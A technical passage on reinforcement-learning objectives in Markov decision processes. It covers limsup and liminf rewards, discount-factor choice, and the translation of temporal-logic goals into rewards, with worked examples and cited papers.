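The reward-per-cost ratio doesn't depend on any finite number of early steps, but it does depend on how often each later reward occurs. The limsup and liminf of the rewards depend on neither. If the rewards take only finitely many values, the limsup is the highest value that occurs infinitely often, and the liminf is the lowest.

### Limits of rewards and limits of averages

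If there are infinitely many reward values, the limsup is defined as the limit, as n grows, of the least upper bound of the rewards from step n onwards. The liminf is defined similarly, using greatest lower bounds. In *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*, Mayr and Munday (2022) give the example −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, …, whose limsup and liminf are both 0 although every reward is negative.

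The limsup and liminf versions of the long-run average apply these limits to the running averages instead of the rewards. For the earlier sequence of 0s and 1s in blocks of doubling length, whose average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, all four limits are different:

| Liminf of rewards | Liminf of averages | Limsup of averages | Limsup of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

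For any sequence of bounded rewards, the four limits come in this order, though some may be equal.

The two kinds of limit can differ even when the averages converge. In *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs*, Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) describe a queue in which, at each step, a customer arrives with probability α, and otherwise one customer leaves if the queue isn't empty. Suppose the reward is 1 when the queue is empty and 0 when it isn't. If α = 0.4, the queue is empty a third of the time, so the average is 1/3, the limsup is 1 and the liminf is 0. If α = 0.5, the queue still empties infinitely often, so the limsup is still 1, but it is empty so rarely that the average is 0. If α is above 0.5, the queue eventually stops emptying, and all these limits are 0.

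As with the maximum, the order of aggregating and averaging matters. Mayr and Munday point out that the expected limsup can differ from the limsup of the expected rewards.

With rewards of 0 and 1, as noted earlier, the limsup becomes the goal of visiting certain states infinitely often, and the liminf the goal of eventually staying in them. Other rewards work the same way at each threshold. For example, if the rewards are 0, 2 and 5, the expected limsup is

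2 × P(rewards of 2 or more recur forever) + 3 × P(rewards of 5 recur forever).

One policy has to serve both thresholds, so we can't maximise the two probabilities separately.

### Solving a finite MDP

As with reachability, the method relies on end components, the sets of states that the agent can keep visiting forever. According to Chatterjee and Henzinger, two facts about them make limit objectives tractable. Under any policy, the states that the agent visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. And if the agent chooses at random among the actions that keep it inside an end component, it visits every state there infinitely often. The problem therefore reduces to deciding where to settle:

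1. **Find the maximal end components**, which *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines as those that no other end component contains. Group the states into sets within which every state can reach every other. Delete any action that might lead out of its set, then any state with no actions left. Repeat until nothing changes.
2. **Score each component.** For the limsup, the score is the highest reward in it. For the liminf, take the reward values from highest to lowest. At each value v, delete the states with rewards below v and look for an end component among the remaining states. The score is the first v for which there is one.
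3. **Choose where to settle.** Give every state in a component an extra action, "settle", which ends the run and pays the component's score. Then maximise the expected payment.

The third step is a reachability problem in which different goals have different values. Chatterjee and Henzinger solve it with a linear program. It finds the smallest non-negative numbers x(s) such that x(s) is at least the value of settling in s and at least the expected x of the next state under every action. They first add a constant to make all rewards positive. This raises every policy's score by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, and it makes never settling, which has value 0, the worst option. The whole method runs in polynomial time.

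For example, suppose a survey robot starts at a base and can move between these places:

| Place | Reward | Possible next places |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | River, or try the hill (path with probability 0.7, ditch with 0.3) |
| Path | 2 | Summit or hut |
| Summit | 9 | Path |
| Hut | 3 | Hut or path |
| River | 5 | Meadow or ledge |
| Meadow | 4 | River |
| Ledge | 20 | River with probability 0.99, ditch with 0.01 |
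| Ditch | 1 | Ditch |

There are three maximal end components. The ledge isn't in any of them, because the robot can't keep visiting it without eventually falling into the ditch.

| Component | Limsup score | Liminf score |
|---|---|---|
| Hill (path, summit, hut) | 9 | 3 |
| Valley (river, meadow) | 5 | 4 |
| Ditch | 1 | 1 |

The hill's liminf score is 3, not 2, because the robot can stay in the hut and avoid the path. Under the limsup, trying the hill is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 and the valley is worth 5, so the robot should try the hill. Under the liminf, trying the hill is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 and the valley is worth 4, so the robot should go to the valley.

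A discounted sum with γ = 0.9 would favour the ledge. If the robot starts at the river, alternating between the river and the ledge is worth about 117, and alternating between the river and the meadow about 45. The robot would visit the ledge 100 times on average before falling.

### What the score leaves out

If the robot lost 1,000 on each of its first million steps, it would lose a billion in total, but the limsup and liminf of its rewards would stay the same. With γ = 0.99, the same losses would lower the discounted sum by 100,000. Under the limit objectives, if the robot could wait at the base, leaving after a million steps would score as well as leaving at once, and only waiting forever would score worse.

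As the earlier comparison of streams showed, the limsup also ignores how long the gaps between good rewards are, even if the gaps keep growing. Once on the hill, the robot scores 9 if it always goes from the path to the summit. It also scores 9 if it goes to the summit with probability one in a million and otherwise to the hut, even though that policy reaches the summit only about once in two million steps. Both policies are optimal, so a solver may return either.

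Whether a set is an end component can depend on whether a risk exists, but not on its size, so the ledge would still be outside every end component if the chance of falling were one in a billion. If every place carried that risk at each step, the ditch would be the only end component and every policy would score 1. Limit objectives therefore cannot distinguish policies in a model where permanent failure is eventually certain, but a discounted sum or the total reward before failure still can.

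### Infinitely many states

In a finite MDP, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for both objectives. That may not be true with infinitely many states, as in a queue with no maximum length or a program with an unbounded counter.

*Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent must visit its start state infinitely often. On each trip, it chooses a number i and fails to return with probability 1/2ⁱ. If it always chooses 10, it gets lost after 1,024 trips on average, so its probability of success is 0. Every policy with finite memory also has probability 0, because its risk per trip never falls below some positive level. But the agent can count its trips and choose 8, then 9, then 10 and so on. Its total risk is then below 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/128, so it succeeds with probability above 99 per cent. Starting from a high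 enough number brings the probability arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy reaches 1.

Capping i at a million, or at any higher number, would make this model finite but lower its optimal value from 1 to 0.

In this example, a step counter is enough, because the agent can work out from it how many trips it has made. T. P. Hill asked in 1979 whether a step counter is always enough for near-optimal play, and Kiefer and colleagues show that it isn't. In their counterexample, the agent passes through an endless series of sections. It has to take risks to reach a good state in any of them, but if it always takes the risks, it eventually makes a fatal transition. The solution is to take risks only until it has reached one good state in the current section, which requires one bit of memory. Kiefer and colleagues prove that a step counter plus one bit is always enough.

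Randomisation can sometimes replace counting. In an example from Mayr and Munday, the agent climbs a ladder with infinitely many rungs. Each step up gives a reward of −1. Leaving from rung i gives a reward of −1/i and returns the agent to the bottom. A deterministic policy with finite memory never leaves from above some highest rung, say rung 50, so the limsup of its rewards is at most −1/50. If the agent leaves each rung with probability ½, then with probability 1 it leaves from every rung infinitely often, so the limsup is 0. More generally, Mayr and Munday prove that if some policy maximises the expected limsup, a stationary policy does too, though it may have to randomise.

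An agent needs less memory for the liminf, and how much it needs depends on whether each state has finitely many possible successors, counting both the agent's options and chance outcomes. Suppose the agent chooses a positive integer i in every round, and a fault with a reward of −1 then occurs with probability 1/2ⁱ, after which the agent recovers. If it chooses 1, 2, 3 and so on, the expected total number of faults is one, so with probability 1 the faults eventually stop. If the agent has only finite memory, the faults recur forever. The example works only because the agent has infinitely many options in one state.

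The table shows how much memory is enough for near-optimal play when the aim is to maximise the probability that a limit is at least 0. The last row comes from *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022). A reward counter stores the total reward so far.

| Limit | Finite MDP | Infinite MDP, finitely many successors per state | Infinite MDP, any number of successors |
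|---|---|---|---|
| Limsup of rewards | None | Step counter and one bit | Step counter and one bit |
| Liminf of rewards | None | None | Step counter |
| Liminf of running averages | None | Step counter and reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |

Mayr and Munday leave open how much memory near-optimal policies need for the expected limsup and liminf when rewards can take any value. An opponent makes the problem harder even with finitely many states. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024) reports that near-optimal play for "infinitely often" can require a step counter and one bit of memory if the opponent moves at the same time as the agent.

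It is also harder to verify a long-run average with infinitely many states. In a finite model with a fixed policy, we can prove that the average is at least ρ by finding a function h of the state such that, in every state x,

ρ + h(x) ≤ r(x) + the expected h of the next state.

Summing this inequality over N steps and dividing by N gives the bound, because h is bounded and its contribution shrinks to 0. In the queue with α = 0.4, the function h(x) = 10 × 1.5ˣ − 5x satisfies the inequality for every queue length x with ρ = 1. The bound would then imply that the queue is always empty, but it is empty only a third of the time. The proof fails because the expected value of h grows in proportion to N. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues add conditions that rule out such functions and that a designer can check one transition at a time.

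### Giving no weight to any single step

Another way to define a limit objective is to assign weights to sets of steps. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses a "diffuse charge", which gives every single step a weight of 0 and the set of all steps a weight of 1. This is possible because the weights have to add up only when finitely many non-overlapping sets are combined. A policy's score is the weighted average of its expected rewards. If the weight of each set is its long-run frequency, the odd steps have a weight of ½ and the score is the long-run average reward.

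Abraham Neyman proved in 2023 that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal in a finite MDP if the charge respects the time value of money. A charge does so if a reward stream scores at least as high as another whenever its running total is never below the other's. A single policy is optimal for all such charges, and any policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 has this property.

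Flesch and colleagues show that without this condition there may be no optimal policy, even in a deterministic MDP with three states. In their example, the steps come in pairs, and in each pair the agent chooses between the rewards 1, 0 and 0, 1. Half of the weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. The other half lies entirely on the even steps, and also entirely on the multiples of 4, of 8 and of every higher power of 2.

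Suppose the agent takes the late reward only in pairs that end on a multiple of 2ⁿ. It then collects all of the second half of the weight and misses only part of the first half, so it scores 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.75 for n = 2 and about 0.999 for n = 10. No policy scores 1, because to collect all of the second half, the agent must take the late reward in a positive share of the pairs, and it gives up an early reward each time. If it never takes the late reward, it scores only ½.

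This charge is artificial, and Neyman's guarantee applies to the long-run average. But the example shows that an objective can have no optimal policy even when every individual step is negligible.

### When to use a limit objective

The limsup suits a service that must recur forever, such as answering requests or returning to a charger. The liminf suits a system that may take any amount of time to stabilise but must then stay stable. The liminf is the wrong choice if the first accident matters, because an agent that has a million collisions and then none gets the same score as one that never has any. If safety matters from the first step, a better objective is to maximise the probability of never entering an unsafe state.

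If long gaps between good rewards matter, the state can record the number of steps since the last good reward, up to a limit N. The agent then gets a reward of 1 while the count is below N and 0 once it reaches N. The liminf of this new reward is 1 if the count stays below N from some step on, but this may be impossible in a random environment. If each step independently produces a good reward with probability 0.9, runs of N failures keep occurring, however large N is, so the liminf is 0. The average of the new reward is more informative. For N = 3 it is 0.999, because the count is at 3 on only one step in a thousand.

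The early steps usually need their own criterion, but adding a discounted sum to the limit objective can leave the agent with no optimal policy. In another example from Flesch and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays where it is. It can leave once, which gives a reward of 0 for that step and 1.5 for every step after it. Its score is half the limit of its rewards plus half a discounted sum with γ = ½, whose weights are scaled to add up to 1.

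| When the agent leaves | Score |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.125 |
| Step 2 | 1.1875 |
| Step 10 | 1.2498 |
| Never | 1 |

It is always better to leave one step later, but never leaving is the worst choice. Ranking policies by the limit first and using the discounted sum only to break ties still leaves no optimal policy, because every policy that eventually leaves has the same limit and the discounted sum favours leaving later.

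A cost for each step before the agent settles avoids this problem. In a finite MDP, the designer can proceed as follows:

1. Compute the best expected limit score V(s) for every state.
2. Keep only the actions that preserve it, meaning those for which the expected V of the next state equals V(s).
3. Treat the states where settling pays V(s) as goal states.
4. Find the policy that reaches a goal state at the lowest expected cost, with a positive cost for every step.

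The last step is a stochastic shortest path problem. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions and settles with probability 1 has the best limit score, so minimising the cost can't lower that score. In the example, the agent leaves at step 1.

After settling in a component, the agent can also maximise its average reward. For the liminf, this is an average-reward problem restricted to the states and actions that keep the reward at or above the component's score. For the limsup, the best average may again require ever longer gaps between good rewards, as with the robot that charges less and less often, so the designer should set a minimum frequency for the good reward.

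## Training on a substitute reward or discount

Most training code maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and some maximises a long-run average. A designer who wants something else, such as the highest probability of reaching a goal, usually trains on one of these as a substitute. Every policy that is optimal for the substitute should also be optimal for the intended objective, even if the two give policies different scores. Whether this holds depends on the reward, the discount factor and the environment.

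### One policy for every discount factor near 1

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it maximises the discounted sum for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a stationary deterministic policy of this kind. Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, give a proof that runs roughly as follows:

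1. The values of a stationary deterministic policy solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ. Each value is therefore one polynomial in γ divided by another.
2. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, so it is either always 0 or changes sign only finitely many times.
3. There are finitely many policies and states, so there is a last change of sign before γ = 1. Above that point the ranking is fixed, and a policy that is best for one γ is best for all of them.

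A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best long-run average reward, because (1 − γ) times its discounted sum approaches its average as γ approaches 1. The converse is false, since an agent that idles for a thousand steps before starting a job worth 1 per step has the same average as one that starts at once, but only the second is Blackwell-optimal. When early rewards matter too, the discounted sum with a high discount factor can therefore be a better training objective than the average.

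The difficulty is that the threshold depends on the environment. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step. The agent can instead try to upgrade it, which earns nothing until the upgrade succeeds, with probability p per step, and 2 per step after that. Upgrading has the higher average for every positive p. Its discounted sum is

2/(1 − γ) × pγ/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

where the second factor is the expected discount for the wait. This exceeds the 1/(1 − γ) from leaving the machine alone only if γ > 1/(1 + p). For p = 0.01 the threshold is just above 0.99, so an agent with the common choice of γ = 0.99 never upgrades. For p = 0.0001 the threshold is about 0.9999. An agent that doesn't know p can't work out which γ it needs. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, add that the required γ may approach 1 as the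 environment grows.

Setting γ extremely high from the start can also cause problems. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* warns that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, and that a neural network may fail to distinguish the best action from the others. With γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 per step has a value of 10,000, and wasting one step lowers that value by only about 1. The network's estimates must therefore be accurate to about one part in 10,000 for the agent to avoid wasting the step.

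*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* raises γ gradually instead. In round k, its algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, a permitted error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². If one policy's average is lower than another's by g, its discounted sum in round k is lower by roughly gk, which eventually exceeds the permitted error. From then on, every round that succeeds returns a policy with the best average. With probability 1, only finitely many rounds fail, as in the staged method for reachability described earlier.

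As with that method, the agent can't tell when its answer has become final. In the upgrade example with p = 0.0001, upgrading becomes the better choice only in round 10,002.

### Several discount factors approaching 1 together

When the discount factor varies with the state, the designer can raise the factors towards 1 at different speeds, and the limit depends on those speeds. It helps to write the discounted sum in a normalised form. Let the stopping rate of a state be μ(s) = 1 − γ(s), and let μₜ be the rate of the state at step t. The normalised score is

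μ₀r₀ + (1 − μ₀)μ₁r₁ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − μ₁)μ₂r₂ + …

In Lloyd Shapley's interpretation, the run stops with probability μ(s) each time it visits a state s, and the agent receives only the reward of the state where it stops. If the reward is always 1, the score is therefore 1 whatever the stopping probabilities are.

Consider an agent that alternates between a state with reward 0 and stopping rate a, where it starts, and a state with reward 1 and stopping rate b. With probability 1 − a the run survives the first state. It then stops in the second with probability b, for a payment of 1, or returns to the start. The score S satisfies

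S = (1 − a)[b + (1 − b)S], so S = (1 − a)b/(a + b − ab).

Here is what happens as ε shrinks to 0:

| Rate a (reward 0) | Rate b (reward 1) | Score | Score at ε = 0.01 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) | 0.497 | 1/2 |
| 3ε | ε | (1 − 3ε)/(4 − 3ε) | 0.244 | 1/4 |
| ε² | ε | (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε − ε²) | 0.990 | 1 |

The discount factors approach 1 in every row, but only equal rates give the long-run average, 1/2. With rates 3ε and ε, the run is three times as likely to stop in the state with reward 0 as in the other state. With rates ε² and ε, it almost never stops in the state with reward 0.

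Gimbert and Zielonka, in *Limits of Multi–Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the general rule for finite MDPs. Suppose that all the stopping rates shrink to 0 and that the ratio of any two rates either converges or grows to infinity. The optimal score then converges to the optimal value of the following objective:

1. Among the states that the run visits infinitely often, keep those whose rates shrink most slowly and ignore the rest.
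2. Take the long-run average of the rewards in the remaining states, weighting each visit in proportion to the state's rate.

In one example, the agent cycles through four states with rates 2/n, 3/n, 4/n² and 5/n². As n grows, the contribution of the last two states goes to zero, and the limit is 2/5 of the first reward plus 3/5 of the second.

The condition on the ratios is necessary. If a designer alternately raised the two factors in the loop, so that a/b kept switching between 1 and 3, the score would keep switching between about 1/2 and 1/4.

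The later paper by Gimbert and Zielonka extends that theorem from optimal scores to policies, for rates that are quotients of polynomials in ε. A single stationary deterministic policy is then optimal for every small enough ε and for the limit objective. They left open how small ε must be.

### Reward per cost from a discounted sum

The theorem gives another way to maximise reward per unit of cost without searching for a price. It requires every cost c(s) to be positive and uses the discount γ(s) = 1 − εc(s) on leaving state s, with ε small enough to keep every factor positive. Future rewards are therefore discounted more after costlier states.

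Let V be the ordinary discounted sum with these factors. Unlike the normalised score, it doesn't multiply each reward by a stopping rate. But the stopping rate is μ(s) = εc(s), so

εr(s) = εc(s) × r(s)/c(s) = μ(s) × r(s)/c(s).

Hence εV is the normalised score for the reward r(s)/c(s). All the rates shrink at the same speed, so no state drops out, and the weights are the costs. In the limit, the score is the long-run value of

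(sum of c × r/c)/(sum of c) = (sum of r)/(sum of c),

which is the reward per cost.

For the five streams A to E, ε = 0.01 already gives nearly the right numbers:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| εV | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Reward per cost | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If chance decides which loop the agent ends up in, the limit is the expectation of the ratio rather than the ratio of the expectations. In the earlier coin-flip example, these are 4.56 and 1 respectively. A designer who pays for a whole fleet's energy should therefore keep to the single-price method.

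### Rewards for goals stated in temporal logic

A goal such as "keep visiting all four rooms" has no natural reward, so researchers have looked for ways to translate such goals into rewards automatically. They usually start from omega-regular goals, which include all LTL formulas. A finite automaton, with some transitions designated as accepting, reads the run. The run meets the goal if the automaton takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The agent's state combines the environment's state with the automaton's.

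The obvious way to turn a goal into a reward is to reward the agent for each accepting transition of the goal's automaton. According to *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), Sadigh and colleagues started this line of work with a reward derived from the automaton, hoping that the policy with the highest discounted sum of rewards would also be the most likely to meet the goal. Later work showed that this policy may not be the most likely to meet it.

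Hahn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. A loose electrical wire blocks the corridor between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A through D and C to B and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens a shorter patrol route.

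Suppose neighbouring rooms are 10 steps apart. The safe round takes 60 steps and the short one 40. The table compares the two plans under several training objectives, ignoring repair time.

| Training objective | Safe | Risky | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: probability of patrolling for ever | 1 | 0.8 | Safe |
| Reward of 1 per round, γ = 0.999 | 16.2 | 19.6 | Risky |
| Reward of 1 per round, long-run average | 0.0167 | 0.0200 | Risky |
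| Jump to a target with probability 0.1 after each round, γ = 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.13 | Risky |
| The same jump, γ = 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.57 | Safe |
| Two discount factors, 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.14 | Risky |
| Two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.9999 | 0.63 | 0.58 | Safe |

With a reward for each completed round, no discount factor makes the safe plan score higher than the risky one. The risky plan averages 0.8/40 rounds per step and the safe plan 1/60, so the risky plan still has the higher return as γ approaches 1. The reward depends on how often the robot finishes a round, while the goal only requires that it never stops finishing them.

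**Translation to reachability.** The first correction, published by Hahn and colleagues in 2019, adds a target state. After each accepting transition, the run jumps to the target with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1, however many steps separate them. But a run that fails after only n accepting transitions still reaches the target with probability 1 − ζⁿ. For n = 10, this is about 0.65 if ζ = 0.9 and 0.05 if ζ = 0.995.

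Raising ζ therefore makes the translation more accurate but lengthens the wait for the target, so the agent needs a higher discount factor. In the patrol example, the safe plan scores higher when γ exceeds about 0.998 for ζ = 0.9, and about 0.9999 for ζ = 0.995.

The other correction, by Bozkurt and colleagues, uses one discount factor on accepting transitions and a higher one elsewhere. The limit theorem explains why this works. Suppose the stopping rate is ε on accepting transitions and ε² on the others. As ε approaches 0, a run that keeps accepting almost certainly stops on an accepting transition. If accepting transitions have reward 1 and the others 0, the normalised score therefore approaches the probability of meeting the goal. In the code, the reward for accepting is ε, which is the stopping rate times the reward of 1.

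Here too, ε must be small compared with the rate of accepting. A run that accepts once every N steps scores about 1/(1 + (N − 1)ε). With ε = 0.01 and N = 100, this is 0.50, so the agent would prefer a 60 per cent chance of a loop that accepts at every step. With ε = 0.001, the score rises to 0.91 and the agent chooses correctly.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Mungojerrie*, describe a tool that includes the early reward scheme and several corrected ones. They warn that the early scheme can select suboptimal policies and state that the corrected ones can't. This holds only with suitable parameters, including a discount factor that again depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

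### Translations to average reward

Average reward has no discount factor to choose, but it needs a more carefully designed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that a memoryless reward isn't enough, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. In its example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then stays at home forever gets the same average reward as one that never leaves home, under any memoryless reward.

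The paper then constructs a reward machine, the kind of automaton described earlier that changes the rewards according to its own memory. The machine keeps track of the goal's automaton and of every transition the agent has seen. Roughly, it works like this:

1. From the transitions seen so far, it finds sets of states where the agent could stay for ever and meet the goal by always taking one fixed action in each state.
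2. It pays 1 per step while the agent is in such a set and follows the fixed actions, and 0 otherwise.
3. If the agent deviates from the fixed actions, the payments stop until it discovers a new transition.

The fixed actions prevent the agent from collecting rewards without meeting the goal. Suppose the agent must keep visiting room 2 and can move freely between rooms 1 and 2. If a machine gave a reward of 1 for every step in either room, the agent would collect as much reward by staying in room 1 forever as by repeatedly visiting room 2.

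Every policy's average reward is at most its probability of meeting the goal, and the two have the same optimal value. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is therefore within 0.01 of the best probability. In the patrol example, the safe plan averages 1 and the risky plan 0.8, because the reward depends on being in a good set, not on finishing rounds quickly.

The construction can need a lot of memory because it has to remember a set of transitions. If the environment and the automaton together have 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 conceivable transitions and up to 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, one state beyond the automaton's own is enough. The construction works for every finite, fully observed MDP, and the main text supports it with proofs rather than experiments.

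*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* uses a simpler reward that existing algorithms can learn from, under two assumptions:

- The environment is communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The goal is an absolute liveness property, which means that adding any finite beginning to a successful run leaves it successful. "Visit the charger infinitely often" qualifies, but "never enter the ditch" doesn't.

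Together, these conditions imply that the best probability of meeting the goal is either 0 or 1. They exclude the patrol robot, which can't recover once it is damaged. The exclusion matters because the method gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, and that reward favoured the risky plan.

Even in a communicating environment, the automaton can get stuck. For the goal "eventually the light stays on for ever, or eventually it stays off for ever", the automaton has to commit to one of the two and can't switch later. The method therefore gives the agent an extra action that resets the automaton but incurs a penalty. This lets the agent recover from a bad commitment without an environment restart.

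The penalty must be large enough to make endless resetting worse than stopping. If a policy collects 19 rewards between resets, its average reward is (19 + c)/20, where c is the reward for a reset. Policies that stop resetting average at least 0, so any c below −19 makes this policy worse than all of them. In general, c should be below −1/p, where p is the lowest long-run frequency of resets among the stationary deterministic policies that never stop resetting. The designer doesn't usually know p, so choosing c raises the same difficulty as choosing γ.

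The guarantee covers only policies that are stationary in the combined state. An agent that resets after one accepting step, then after two, then after three, and so on, has the same average as one that never resets, but it may fail the goal.

The experiments used ten environments with 4 to 2,592 states, or up to 15,426 when the automaton's state was included. In the first test, training ran without resetting the environment. The paper compared its new average-reward method with two discounted methods, the reachability translation and the two-factor translation. It tried 200 random parameter settings for each method in each environment, with 10 million steps per setting. In many environments, the discounted methods did not learn a successful policy under any setting. The average-reward method found policies that succeeded with probability 1 in every environment, though not under every setting.

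The second test allowed the discounted methods to restart the environment, and the researchers tuned all the methods by hand. The average-reward method, still without restarts, was the fastest in three environments and tied in one. These are some of the training times in seconds:

| Environment | Average reward with resets | Reachability | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen lake | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
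| Windy grid | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| Double grid | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |

The advantage is therefore clearest for systems that can't restart. A reset reward of −1 was enough in eight of the ten environments, but one needed −150.

The paper also combines a goal with an ordinary reward, as in the example of the robot that should work as much as possible but keep returning to its charger. The agent normally collects the ordinary reward. At each step, the machine has a small probability β of switching to a lower reward, which lasts until the agent makes an accepting transition. With β = 0.05, the agent met the goal with probability 1 in all seven test environments. Its average reward was 0.999 in the environment where the optimum was 1, and at most 0.1 below the optimum in the others.

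### Total and discounted reward in environments with cycles

When every run ends, the designer often cares about the undiscounted total but trains on a discounted sum. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, study how much total reward this can lose. If the training error is 0, their bound on the loss is

2L√ξ(1 − γ)M,

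where L is the length of the longest run, M is the largest value estimate, and ξ measures how poorly the training data cover the states and actions that policies visit. More training can't reduce this term, because it depends on γ and not on the error.

If rewards are at most R in size and M is as large as discounting allows, R/(1 − γ), then the bound is 2LR√ξ at every γ, which is no better than the obvious limit of 2LR on the difference between two totals. The bound shrinks as γ rises only if M stays limited, for example when all runs are short. When the agent can cycle forever, L is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

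Yin and colleagues also give an example with a cycle. The agent starts in state 1 and can move to state 2 for a reward of −1. From there it can end the run for another −1, or return to state 1 for a reward of γ. Cycling forever gives a discounted sum of −1, and ending the run gives −1 − γ, so the agent cycles. But each round adds γ − 1, which is negative, to the undiscounted total, so that total falls without limit, while ending the run would have given −2.

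They conclude that raising γ can't close the gap, but in this example the reward for returning rises together with γ. If we fix that reward at 0.9, the agent cycles only when γ is below about 0.966. More generally, if every endless cycle in a fixed finite MDP has a negative average reward, Blackwell's result implies that the failure can't occur at every γ. Ending the run has an average reward of 0, so it has the higher return once γ is close enough to 1. The practical problem is again how close γ has to be. If each round of the cycle loses a small amount δ, γ has to be above about 1 − δ/3, which is 0.9997 for δ = 0.001.

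One remedy is to change the value of ending the run. In the original example, an end state worth 2/γ makes ending better than cycling at every γ, without changing which policy has the best total. Yin and colleagues prove a rule for deterministic environments where every step before the end gives the same negative reward r. The discounted sum ranks policies in the same order as the total when the end state is worth more than r/(1 − γ), and in the opposite order when it is worth less.

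With r = −1 and γ = 0.99, the critical value is −100. The usual end value of 0 is therefore safe, but an agent that expects an end value of −150 will delay ending the episode as long as it can. If r is positive, the end value must be less than r/(1 − γ).

For less regular tasks, Yin and colleagues adjust the rewards in stored runs so that runs with higher totals also have higher discounted sums. They report that this makes training less sensitive to γ and improves performance on long runs.

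### Checking a substitute before training on it

The designer can test a substitute reward or discount factor on models small enough to solve exactly. The tests should distinguish three faults: a reward that is wrong at every discount factor, a discount factor that is too low, and a learning algorithm that hasn't found the optimum.

1. **Build small models with the same hazards.** They should contain the task's cycles, traps and delays, with realistic probabilities. A model of the patrol without the wire would show no difference between the objectives.

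2. **Solve each model for the intended objective.** This gives the best achievable score.

3. **Solve it for the substitute at several discount factors**, such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, and score each resulting policy on the intended objective. If the policy is wrong at every γ, as with the reward per round, the designer has to change the reward. If it becomes right above some γ, the reward may be usable.

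4. **Check for ties.** The solver may return any optimal policy, so the designer should score the worst of them. This is especially important for average reward, which ignores the early steps.

5. **Find out how the threshold moves.** The designer can make failures rarer, delays longer and the model larger, then solve it again. In the upgrade example, the distance between the threshold and 1 is about p, so a tenfold drop in p calls for a tenfold smaller 1 − γ. If the threshold at realistic sizes is above any γ that trains reliably, the designer needs another translation. The same test applies to ζ, ε and the reset penalty.

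6. **Train on the small model and check the learned policy exactly.** Hahn and colleagues built Mungojerrie for this purpose. It trains an agent on a finite model and passes the learned policy to a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of meeting the goal. In one example, a gambler with 5 units makes fair bets, wants to reach 7, and gives up on falling to 1 unit for the second time. The learned policy succeeds with probability 5/7, which is optimal.

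This step can reveal learning problems that don't show up when the model is solved exactly. Hahn and colleagues compared two automata for the same goal on a model with 108 decision points. After 2,000 episodes, training with one automaton reliably produced a policy that met the goal with probability 1. Training with the other usually produced a policy that met it with probability ½, because long misleading sequences made the agent commit too early.

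7. **Vary γ in the full environment too.** The designer can train at two or more discount factors and compare the policies on long, undiscounted runs. A clear difference shows that γ matters. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the values may be too low. In the upgrade example with p = 0.0001, agents trained at 0.99 and 0.999 agree, and both leave the machine alone.

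## Changing the update rule of a learning algorithm

The designer can keep the reward and change the rule by which the learning algorithm updates its value estimates, instead of training on a substitute reward or discount factor. For the discounted sum, this rule comes from the Bellman equation, which adds the next reward to the discounted value of the next state. Other aggregators have similar equations that replace the addition with another operation. For example, the equation for the maximum takes the larger of the next reward and the value of the next state. Such rules work best when transitions are deterministic. Random transitions often make extra memory necessary. For limit objectives, the rule doesn't use the reward.

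### Adding one reward at a time

Tang and colleagues build an aggregator from three parts:

- an initial value, which is the result for an empty list of rewards
- an update, which combines one reward with the result for all the rewards after it
- a final step, which turns the result into a score

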